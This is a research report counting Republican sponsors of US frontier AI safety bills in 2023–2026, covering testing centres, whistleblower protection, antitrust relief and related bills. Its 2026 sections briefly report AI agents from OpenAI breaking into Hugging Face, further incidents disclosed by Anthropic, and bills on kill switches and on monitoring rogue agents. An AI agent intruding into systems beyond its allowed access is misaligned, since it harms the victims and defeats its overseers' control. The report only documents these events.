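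Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, sponsored S. 4178. This is easy to get wrong because Ripon Advance's *Senate committee passes bipartisan AI bill supported by Blackburn, Young* opens by calling it a bill "proposed by" Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Todd Young, and names Cantwell as the sponsor only afterward. The bill Young sponsored himself came two years later.

S. 3162, S. 4769 and H.R. 9720 fit the inclusion rule loosely because they cover all kinds of AI systems. They count, as Thune's S. 3312 does, because their main purpose is testing or reporting. Excluding these three bills would remove only Jim Risch of Idaho from the count.

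The two bills from Ted Lieu (D-California) and Ken Buck (R-Colorado) make a much larger difference. H.R. 2894 would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control. The bill concerns mass casualties, but it governs weapons systems, not AI models, and would have applied however simple the software was. H.R. 4223 would have created a commission on AI, not an office to oversee models.

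Buck was the only Republican on either bill at introduction, as U.S. Congress' *H.R. 2894* (2023) and *H.R. 4223* (2023) show. Six more House Republicans later joined one or both, according to LegiScan's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* and *National AI Commission Act*, bringing the total to seven, more than all the House bills that count as frontier AI safety bills. In the Senate, ProPublica's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* lists only Democrats and an independent as cosponsors of Ed Markey's companion to the nuclear bill.

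Several other AI bills with Republican support fall further outside the rule. Marsha Blackburn joined Mark Warner (D-Virginia) on a bill to support American participation in writing technical standards, and Jerry Moran joined Cantwell on AI training for small businesses, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*. Brandon Williams (R-New York) sponsored the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which mainly concerned research. The New Democrat Coalition's *NDC AI Endorsement Slate* lists one Republican cosponsor on H.R. 3369, which ordered a study of how to show that AI systems are trustworthy.

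This count omits the Secure AI Act (H.R. 9737 in the House and S. 4230 in the Senate), which is the hardest omission to defend. LegiScan's *US HB9737* describes a bill on handling AI security and safety incidents, which is close to the subject of H.R. 9720. The totals here are minimums because they exclude any Republicans who signed on to the Secure AI Act.

### Totals by chamber

| Measure | Senate | House | Both |
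|---|---|---|---|
| Bills counted | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Distinct Republican signers | 11 | 4 or 5 | 15 or 16 |
| Republican-led bills | 2 or 3 | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Republican share of signers | 16 of 33 (48%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |

Four House Republicans sponsored or cosponsored a qualifying bill if Dan Crenshaw of Texas was one of the two unnamed cosponsors of H.R. 9497, and five did if he wasn't. The number of Republican-led bills depends on whether Ted Budd of North Carolina or Markey was the formal sponsor of S. 2346, which they announced together.

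Eleven of the 49 Republican senators (22 percent) signed on to at least one bill, compared with about 2 percent of House Republicans. Adding the two Lieu–Buck bills would raise the House total to between 10 and 12 members but leave the Senate total unchanged. Even on that looser count, House Republicans were much less likely than Republican senators to sign on.

Six Republicans signed two of the ten bills:

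- John Thune (South Dakota): S. 3162 and S. 3312
- Roger Wicker (Mississippi): S. 3312 and S. 4178
- Shelley Moore Capito (West Virginia): S. 3312 and S. 4769
- Marsha Blackburn (Tennessee): S. 3162 and S. 4178
- Ted Budd (North Carolina): S. 2346 and S. 2399
- Jay Obernolte (California): H.R. 9497 and H.R. 9720

These six account for 12 of the 22 Republican signatures. Budd's two bills were launched as a pair, so his second signature adds less than the others. Crenshaw would be a seventh if he cosponsored H.R. 9497. Buck, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Marc Molinaro of New York each signed both Lieu–Buck bills, but none of the bills counted here.

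The 44 percent Republican share may mostly reflect how sponsors recruited cosponsors rather than broad acceptance. The Congressional Record for November 15, 2023, lists three Republicans and three Democrats on S. 3312. The reported version, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), lists four of each, because Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, and Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, had joined. S. 4178 started with two of each, and by December 18, 2024, GovInfo listed four of each and one independent.

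The number of different Republicans who signed these bills was small. That number is a better guide to how far support had spread than the Republican share of a bill's sponsors. If sponsors added members in pairs, one from each party, to keep a bill bipartisan, that share would stay near half however many Republicans were willing to sign.

An even smaller group of six Republicans, all senators, signed on to a bill with enforceable duties for companies. Four of them backed S. 3312, whose reporting duties would have applied mainly to organizations using AI systems. Only Romney and Moran signed on to a bill that would have regulated frontier developers specifically, and neither backed any of the other nine bills.

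### How the support formed in 2023

The first bills that count dealt with biological and chemical weapons. In July 2023, Budd and Markey proposed that the federal office for health emergencies monitor and report on the danger that AI could help create new pathogens, according to Akin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). Crenshaw and Anna Eshoo (D-California) introduced the House version. A second Senate bill would have required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to prepare a response strategy.

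Senator Ted Budd's office used the phrase "potential catastrophic threats" for the misuse of AI in *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*. Budd was therefore willing to put catastrophic risk at the center of an AI bill well before the Romney group formed. His bills assigned work to health officials and placed no requirements on AI developers. Budd was the only cosponsor of S. 2399, according to AIP's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*.

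The most demanding Republican proposal of 2023 was a one-page framework for an AI law rather than a bill. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), who led a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, published it in September. It would have required companies building advanced general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body, which would run a licensing system. It also called for making AI companies legally liable for harm.

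Hawley and Blumenthal did not turn the framework into a licensing bill before the Congress ended, so the tally omits Hawley even though he had endorsed stricter oversight than most of the Republicans in it. Sponsorship alone therefore understates how much oversight at least one Republican was willing to support in 2023.

The bills that followed that autumn were milder and drew more Republicans. Thune, Blackburn and Risch joined Ben Ray Luján (D-New Mexico) as original cosponsors of the TEST AI Act on October 30, according to U.S. Congress' *S. 3162* (2023). The bill was meant to improve the government's own ability to test AI. In Office of Senator Jim Risch's *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2023), Risch cited AI's research benefits and warned that "malevolent actors" would exploit it.

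Thune introduced S. 3312 sixteen days later. He wanted "basic rules of the road" that would protect consumers and limit government intervention, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill from Thune, Capito, Wicker ramps up AI innovation, accountability*. President Biden had issued a broad executive order on AI at the end of October, and lawmakers seemed more determined to legislate after it, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Ramps Up Its Focus on Artificial Intelligence*. A Republican could support Thune's bill as a way for Congress to limit regulation before agencies acted, so sponsoring it does not necessarily indicate concern about frontier models.

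### The Senate roadmap

Chuck Schumer (D-New York), then the majority leader, had meanwhile recruited Young, Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota) and Martin Heinrich (D-New Mexico) to work on AI policy. The group spent almost a year consulting companies and other interested parties, partly through forums open to all senators. It published a 33-page roadmap on May 15, 2024.

Jalonick (2024) reported in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* that the four senators wanted at least $32 billion over three years for AI development and safeguards. Their recommendations included new testing standards to help identify potential harms and new transparency requirements for AI products. They left it to the Senate's committees to draft the legislation.

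Rounds defended the spending by citing foreign competition, possible cures for disease and better weapons. Young said that people began to speculate about future risks as soon as they saw what ChatGPT could do. Both endorsed safeguards as part of a large package that also promised research money, so it is hard to know how much either would have supported the safeguards alone.

S. 4178 is the closest the four senators who wrote the roadmap came to sponsoring a frontier AI safety bill together. Young signed it on April 18, almost a month before the roadmap appeared. Rounds and Schumer joined after the Commerce Committee voted on July 31. Neither is on LegiScan's list of sponsors from after that vote, but both are on the reported version of the bill. By the end of the Congress, all of them except Heinrich had signed a bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law.

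### The Romney group

Romney, Moran, Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) thought the most extreme risks needed a separate proposal. In April 2024 they sent a framework to the leaders of Schumer's working group. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Reed's office described it as the first congressional framework devoted to those risks. It covered hardware, development and deployment, but only for the largest and most advanced models.

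The framework proposed putting either an agency or a coordinating body in charge. The senators set a May 17 deadline for comments, which was two days after the roadmap came out. The bill they introduced on December 19 proposed an office in the Commerce Department to fill that role. It also added radiological threats to the biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats named in April. Maggie Hassan (D-New Hampshire), who had cosponsored Portman's bill in 2022, joined as a fifth signer.

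Romney's explanation changed too. In April he spoke of enormous risks "to national security and our humanity at large". In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Maggie Hassan's office, he kept most of that sentence but dropped the reference to humanity and added a sentence about terrorists and adversaries. The same statement promised a "presumption of approval" for new models. Moran said the senators had received feedback from the technology industry, government and others, but did not say which changes came from it.

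Donald Trump had won the presidential election six weeks earlier, and only 15 days of the Congress remained. Romney, who was about to retire, called the bill a starting point for Congress and the incoming administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, calling the proposal a "bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress.

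The late introduction of S. 5616 explains why it received no committee action and makes its cosponsor count hard to interpret. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists one Republican cosponsor, Moran. He had been part of the group since April, so the bill gained no new Republican between the framework and its introduction. Other Republicans had two weeks, over Christmas, to sign a bill that was certain to lapse, so their not signing is weak evidence that they opposed it.

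### Committee approval without a floor vote

The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired, approved S. 4178, S. 3162 and S. 4769 on July 31, 2024. The committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* names Young, Blackburn and Wicker as Republican supporters of S. 4178 but gives no vote count. It also says that more than 45 technology companies, organizations and AI safety advocates had urged passage that week.

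The Republican supporters emphasized different things. Young said that voluntary standards would help innovation "while accounting for potential risks". Blackburn talked about testbeds at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, removing regulatory barriers, detecting fentanyl and securing the border, but did not mention dangerous models. This report counts her support because the bill qualifies, but her statement gives little reason to think that frontier safety attracted her to it.

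Senator Shelley Moore Capito presented her bill, S. 4769, as a common-sense, voluntary measure. It would have had NIST write guidelines for independent evaluators of AI companies' systems, according to her office's *Capito, Hickenlooper Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Create Guidelines for Third Party Audits*. The committee approved it a week after she introduced it.

After the committee approved these bills in July, it still had to report them formally before they could go on the Senate's calendar. It reported S. 3162 on December 17, according to The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*, and S. 3312, S. 4178 and S. 4769 a day later. By then, 20 weeks had passed since the vote, and the Congress had 16 days left. With so little time, the practical way to pass a bill was by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, is not on any of the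 signer lists.

Republicans did not control the Senate floor in 2024, so their leaders were not mainly responsible for the lack of a vote there. Schumer set the schedule, and he eventually signed S. 4178 himself. But Jalonick reported that in May he had named three other AI bills, on deceptive election content and political advertising, among the chamber's highest priorities. She also wrote that any AI legislation would be difficult to pass in an election year with a divided Congress. After November, Republicans knew they would soon control both chambers and could write their own version, which may have been another obstacle.

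The House is a better test of Republican leaders. In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created a task force on AI chaired by Obernolte and Lieu. It had 24 members from 20 committees, according to the two chairs in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu). Obernolte and Lieu introduced H.R. 9497 on September 9 with Lucas, the Republican chairman of the Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat.

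H.R. 9497 resembled the main part of S. 4178. It would have given the government a permanent center for evaluating AI, called the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists 11 endorsers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety rules. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* reports that the committee approved the bill by voice vote two days after its introduction, in a session that advanced nine AI bills. The committee also approved H.R. 9720 by voice vote on September 25, according to Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

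These voice votes show that no organized Republican opposition stopped the bills in committee. Republicans controlled the House for another 16 weeks, but Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* shows no action on H.R. 9497 after September 11. Republican leaders did not give the bill a floor vote, even though it had a Republican sponsor, a Republican chairman's support and the backing of leading AI companies. Johnson may have been waiting for the task force's report, which came out in December.

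## Which Republicans sponsored these bills in 2025 and 2026?

At least 14 Republicans sponsored or cosponsored a frontier AI safety bill in the 119th Congress, almost as many as the 15 or 16 in the 118th. Nine were House members, up from four or five, and five were senators, down from 11. The bills would also place more requirements on AI companies. Six Republicans backed a bill that would regulate frontier developers directly, compared with two in the previous Congress.

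### The bills and who signed them

Republicans in the table signed on to the bills at introduction unless marked "later". Nathaniel Moran, a House member from Texas, is a different person from Jerry Moran, the Kansas senator who joined Romney's bill in 2024.

| Bill | Introduced | Sponsor | Republican signers | Main provision | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 15, 2025 | Grassley (R) | Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley | Protection for employees who report AI dangers | Attempt at unanimous consent, late September 2026 |
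| H.R. 3460, House companion to S. 1792 | May 15, 2025 | Obernolte (R) | Obernolte; Moolenaar (later) | Same as S. 1792 | Referral to committee, May 15, 2025 |
| S. 2938, AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 29, 2025 | Hawley (R) | Hawley; Blackburn (later) | Compulsory federal testing | Referral to committee, September 29, 2025 |
| S. 3952, Future of AI Innovation Act | February 26, 2026 | Young (R) | Young, Blackburn | A basis in law for CAISI | Referral to committee, February 26, 2026 |
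| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | By June 25, 2026 | Foushee (D) or Obernolte (R) | Obernolte | A basis in law for CAISI | Committee approval, June 25, 2026 |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | July 23, 2026 | Obernolte (R) | Obernolte, Houchin, Franklin | Risk frameworks, audits and verifiers | Referral to committee, July 23, 2026 |
| H.R. 9914, Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | July 23, 2026 | Probably Latta (R) | Latta, Harrigan, Issa, Miller-Meeks, Nathaniel Moran, Obernolte | Antitrust relief for sharing frontier-model risks | Introduction |
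| S. 5105, Senate companion to H.R. 9914 | July 23, 2026 | Schiff (D) | Banks | Same as H.R. 9914 | Introduction |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | July 23, 2026 | Lieu (D) | Nathaniel Moran | A means of shutting down advanced systems | Introduction |

The records behind these lists have different dates. The U.S. Senate text of S. 3952 shows only the sponsors as of the day it was introduced. The U.S. House of Representatives list for H.R. 9925 covers sponsors through September 9, 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, published on September 16, names only Lieu and Moran for the AI Kill Switch Act.

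Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats (U.S. Senate, 2025). Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined in October 2025. Obernolte and Lieu introduced the House companion, and John Moolenaar (R-Michigan) cosponsored it three weeks later. The bill-tracking site BillTrack50 lists Obernolte, Moolenaar and six Democrats as the House bill's sponsors.

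Hawley's S. 2938 began with one cosponsor, Richard Blumenthal. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee became the second on March 19, 2026, according to PolicyRisk, another tracking site. She chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her position might be enough to get the bill considered there, although opposition from AI companies could still stop it. In June she was the only sponsor or cosponsor among the committee's 28 members, according to the bill tracker Legisletter, and the committee had taken no action.

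Jim Banks (R-Indiana) cosponsored S. 5105, which Adam Schiff (D-California) introduced. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists Schiff as introducing it "for himself and Mr. Banks", and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists one Republican cosponsor and no Democratic ones. Banks's office put his name first when it announced the proposal, so the press release makes S. 5105 look like a Republican bill.

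*Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides) lists six Republican supporters of the House version. AIP counts five Republican cosponsors, so the sixth supporter should be the sponsor, probably Bob Latta of Ohio.

The sponsor of H.R. 9363 is less certain. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes it as Obernolte's bill. Legis1, a political news and data service, reports that Valerie Foushee (D-North Carolina) introduced it with him.

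### How the totals changed

| Measure | Senate, 118th | Senate, 119th | House, 118th | House, 119th | Both, 118th | Both, 119th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills counted | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Distinct Republican signers | 11 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 9 | 15 or 16 | 14 |
| Republican-led bills | 2 or 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 6 or 7 |
| Republican share of signers | 16 of 33 (48%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |

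Five of the 53 Republican senators (9 percent) signed on to at least one bill, down from 22 percent. The share of House Republicans who did so rose from about 2 percent to about 4 percent.

The drop in the Senate has a lot to do with there being fewer bills to sign. The average number of Republican signers per Senate bill in the table fell only slightly, from 2.3 in the 118th Congress to 2.0 in the 119th. Blackburn signed three of the four Senate bills in the 119th.

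The rise in House Republican sponsors depends on H.R. 9914. Latta, Pat Harrigan (North Carolina), Darrell Issa (California) and Mariannette Miller-Meeks (Iowa) signed on to that bill and no other. Without it, five House Republicans would remain, about the same as in 2023–2024. Excluding its Senate companion as well would remove Banks and leave nine Republicans across both chambers.

Four Republicans accounted for 11 of the 21 Republican signatures. Obernolte signed four bills, Blackburn three, and Hawley and Nathaniel Moran two each. Only Moolenaar (H.R. 3460) and Blackburn (S. 2938) signed a bill after its introduction, compared with at least five such signatures in the previous Congress. Members have had less time to join the July 2026 bills, and Congress was in recess for much of that time.

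Republicans led about twice as many bills in 2025 and 2026 as before. Part of the increase probably comes from their winning the Senate, since a bill is more likely to get a hearing if its sponsor is in the majority party.

The share of signatures hardly changed, and it overstates Republican interest in both Congresses because it leaves out bills that no Republican signed. For instance, Mark Warner (D-Virginia) introduced the Secure AI Development Act on July 21, 2026, to set up a framework for testing frontier models before release. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) names no Republican partner on the bill.

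What Republicans were willing to require of companies changed more. Hawley and Blackburn backed compulsory testing. Obernolte, Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida backed the FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency orders, and Nathaniel Moran backed a mandatory shutdown mechanism. In the 118th Congress, only Romney and Jerry Moran had signed on to a bill aimed at frontier developers. Counting Grassley and Moolenaar, who backed the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, eight Republicans supported requirements on companies, compared with six in 2023–2024 if Thune's bill on how organizations use AI is included.

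Committees approved six of the ten bills counted for the 118th Congress, including Thune's, which had enforceable duties. Of the nine from the 119th, only H.R. 9363 has a recorded committee approval, and it places no duties on developers.

These totals could still change before the Congress ends on January 3, 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, so any Republican who reintroduces one of these bills in January will be in the minority party.

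### Protection for whistleblowers

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI. In 2024 he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That year, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

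S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 would protect current and former employees, along with independent contractors, who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire AI technology. An AI violation can be a breach of federal law or, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The second meaning is the one that would have helped the employees who wrote in 2024, since the danger need not be illegal.

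An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement, back pay and damages, according to a copy of Grassley's announcement on Capitol Releases. The employee could take the case to a federal district court and ask for a jury. On PolicyRisk's reading, the employee would have to sue within six years of the violation or three years of learning the facts, whichever is earlier. Employers could not use contracts or arbitration agreements to make staff give up these rights. The bill would not cover common software such as word processors and map tools.

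The bill would legally bar a company from punishing an employee who speaks up, but it would not require the company to test a model or tell the government anything about it. Oversight would depend on an employee noticing a problem and deciding to report it. Sayidali and her coauthors want Congress to widen the current proposals before passing them.

Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy (R-Louisiana). Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in early November.

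### Antitrust relief for sharing warnings

H.R. 9914 had more Republican sponsors than any other bill in the table, and it would not require companies to do anything. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so AI companies may worry that warning one another about a dangerous model, or agreeing to hold one back, would look like collusion.

The bill and its companion, S. 5105, would let companies share information in good faith to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk. They would also let companies coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of a high-risk model, if they gave written notice first. Companies could work through bodies such as CAISI or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption, and price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal.

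The bill covers risks including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, loss of control, and the theft of American models, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Theft includes distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of queries and trains a cheaper copy on the answers. The bill meets the inclusion rule because weapons and loss of control are among its central subjects. It would not meet the rule if it dealt only with distillation by Chinese companies.

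Its Republican supporters may have had different provisions in mind. The headline of Banks's release mentions Chinese espionage, but the release does not mention agreements to delay a model, which the Whitesides release describes. Latta, at least, knew about these agreements. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* shows that in June he had proposed an exemption for delaying deployment.

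According to an August 2026 article in Just Security, the case for the bill is that competition leaves each company less time to build safeguards, while uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from acting together. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies' requests for an exemption to coordinate on safety. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he thought they wanted barriers to protect them from challengers.

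OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same day that his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and did not need a waiver. If he is right, companies can already do some of what the bill would allow. But the exemption would matter most for agreements between competitors to delay a product, which carry more legal risk than conversations about safety. The talks did not appear to cover such an agreement.

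The proposal may become law as part of the defense bill, without S. 5105 ever getting a vote. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described the effort to add it. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (Asianet Newsable) relays a Bloomberg report in which one unnamed person said the proposal was already in the bill. Portman's catastrophic-risk bill became law as part of a defense bill in 2022.

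### The June 2026 House Science markup

The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills on June 25, 2026. The most important for frontier safety was H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would measure the risks of advanced AI systems and support the exchange of information about them.

The vote was 29 to 0, according to Legis1. In 2024 the same committee approved a similar bill, H.R. 9497, by voice vote. The unanimous recorded vote is better evidence that rank-and-file Republicans accepted a federal testing center, but it does not increase the number of signers, and voting for voluntary standards carried little political risk. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Republicans had struck down or barred several of her party's priorities, so members were voting on a list that Republicans had largely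 chosen.

H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have NIST build a database of AI flaws that create security or safety risks. NIST already keeps one for ordinary software vulnerabilities. The bill's title and subject closely follow those of H.R. 9720, which Obernolte cosponsored in 2024, and it meets the inclusion rule for the same reason H.R. 9720 does. The totals above don't count anyone who signed on to H.R. 9333, so they are minimums.

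The other eight bills concern federal data, research computing, education, the AI workforce, consumer deception, model documentation and the energy and water that data centers use. H.R. 6461, sponsored by Sarah McBride (D-Delaware), comes closest to qualifying. It would have NIST write guidance on documenting AI models, but it is not counted because its purpose is to help customers compare products. Members also amended some of the bills during the session to cover agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to Govly's *Full Committee Markup of Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026).

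### Bills close to the line

H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, is the other bill that may have Republican cosponsors missing from this count. Don Beyer (D-Virginia) introduced it in March 2026. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on what developers must publish about the training data and algorithms behind foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. Fully open-source models would be exempt. Legisletter's *AI Regulation*, a tracking page from June 2026, says developers would also have to publish risk assessments. It lists three cosponsors but doesn't give their parties. The bill meets the rule on reporting, so any Republicans among the three would raise the total, to 17 at most.

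Darin LaHood (R-Illinois) leads the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919), which would have the National Security Agency write a playbook for protecting AI technology from theft. The bill is not in the count because it would help companies guard a model but would not have anyone examine what the model can do. It could arguably be included because stolen weights could give a hostile government a dangerous system, and LaHood would then be the fifteenth Republican counted.

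August Pfluger (R-Texas) got a bill further than any Republican in the table. The House passed his Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 1736) on November 19, 2025, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). It would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorists use generative AI. Rick Scott of Florida leads the Senate version. The bill is broader than Budd's 2023 bills on biological threats because it covers terrorists' use of AI applications in general, including uses that wouldn't cause mass casualties. A looser definition of catastrophic risk would include Pfluger and Scott.

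Lieu and Obernolte also introduced a broad package in spring 2026, based on recommendations from the task force they had chaired. Lieu's office says the package aims to improve AI standards and evaluation, and that it also covers research, small business, AI-enabled crime and education. Counting it would give Obernolte a fifth bill but would not add a new Republican sponsor.

Some Republican bills mainly address liability or the foreign extraction of American AI models, rather than testing, reporting or an oversight office. Hawley joined Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) on S. 2937, which would make developers liable for harm their systems cause. Cynthia Lummis (R-Wyoming) proposed S. 2081, which would instead give developers immunity from civil suits if they meet certain conditions. A proposal by Bill Huizenga (R-Michigan) would have the government identify foreign entities that extract American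 models.

### Announced but not introduced

Republicans also put their names to four proposals that were still only drafts, outlines or announcements.

| Proposal | Republican | Form | Introduced since? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn | Discussion draft | No introduction on record |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte | Discussion draft, June 2026 | In part, as H.R. 9925 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mike Lawler (New York) | Announcement, September 9, 2026 | Not by September 16, 2026 |
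| SAFE AI Act | Celeste Maloy (Utah) | Outline; Maloy joined in November 2026 | No introduction on record |

Obernolte and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Trahan stressed that the text could change in response to comments, ArcaMax reported.

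At most seven weeks later, the two introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as a stand-alone bill. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader draft. The draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while H.R. 9925 would block a narrower set of state rules with no end date. This report counts Obernolte as a sponsor only for the stand-alone bill.

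The available record does not show that Blackburn's draft has been introduced as a bill. Steptoe's tracker, which does not cover every bill, did not list it among restrictions on AI developers in June 2026. The tally still includes Blackburn because of her three other bills.

Lawler and Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) announced the Stop Rogue AI Act after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill would ask NIST for ways to discover and control AI agents. NIST's guidelines would advise organizations on how to track the agents they run, check who built them, monitor what they do and decide which uses to accept. WLRN's description of the bill includes no mention of penalties for developers. Thune's talks with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a revised version of his 2023 bill had produced nothing to sign by mid-September.

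Counting all four proposals would add Lawler and Maloy and bring the total to 16.

### Introductions by month

| Month | Counted bills introduced | Related events |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2 | |
| September 2025 | 1 | |
| February 2026 | 1 | |
| June 2026 | 1 | Great American AI Act draft; Latta's antitrust amendment |
| July 2026 | 4, all on July 23 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in (July 16); OpenAI accepts responsibility (July 21); Anthropic discloses three more (July 30) |
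| August 2026 | 0 | |
| September 2026, to the 16th | 0 | Stop Rogue AI Act announced (September 9) |

The June entry is an estimate. House bills receive their numbers in order, and H.R. 9363 falls where bills from that month should.

Four of the nine bills were introduced two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but three of them had begun earlier. The FRONTIER Act came out of the June draft, and Latta had filed the idea behind H.R. 9914 and S. 5105 before anyone disclosed the incident. Only the AI Kill Switch Act could have begun as a response to the break-in, and its drafters would have had at most a week to write it.

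The incident may still have affected when sponsors introduced bills they had already written. The calendar may have too, because the House usually leaves for summer recess in late July and members like to file bills before they go. Sponsors introduced three of the ten bills from the 118th Congress in July 2023, when there was no such incident. The White House had also drawn more attention to the issue in early June by asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review.

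The incidents had a clearer effect on existing sponsors, who pushed harder for their bills. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September to ask for a vote on S. 2938, then almost a year old. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" as proof of the danger, and that Lieu, Trahan and Obernolte were promoting their existing bills with new energy. This had not yet brought in more Republicans. In mid-September the FRONTIER Act still had the same three it had started with in July.

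## Did security-framed bills attract more Republicans?

Security-framed bills attracted slightly more Republicans, but the result is fragile. The three bills that their sponsors justified mainly by national security averaged 3.0 Republican signers each, compared with 2.1 for the other 16 bills counted in the 118th and 119th Congresses. One bill, H.R. 9914, accounts for the difference. If three early bills on biological threats are also counted as security-framed, that group averages fewer Republican signers than the rest.

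### Sorting the bills

A bill counts as security-framed if national security or foreign adversaries are the main justification given in its title, its findings or its sponsors' launch statement. Findings here include any "sense of Congress" clause, which states Congress's opinion without creating a duty.

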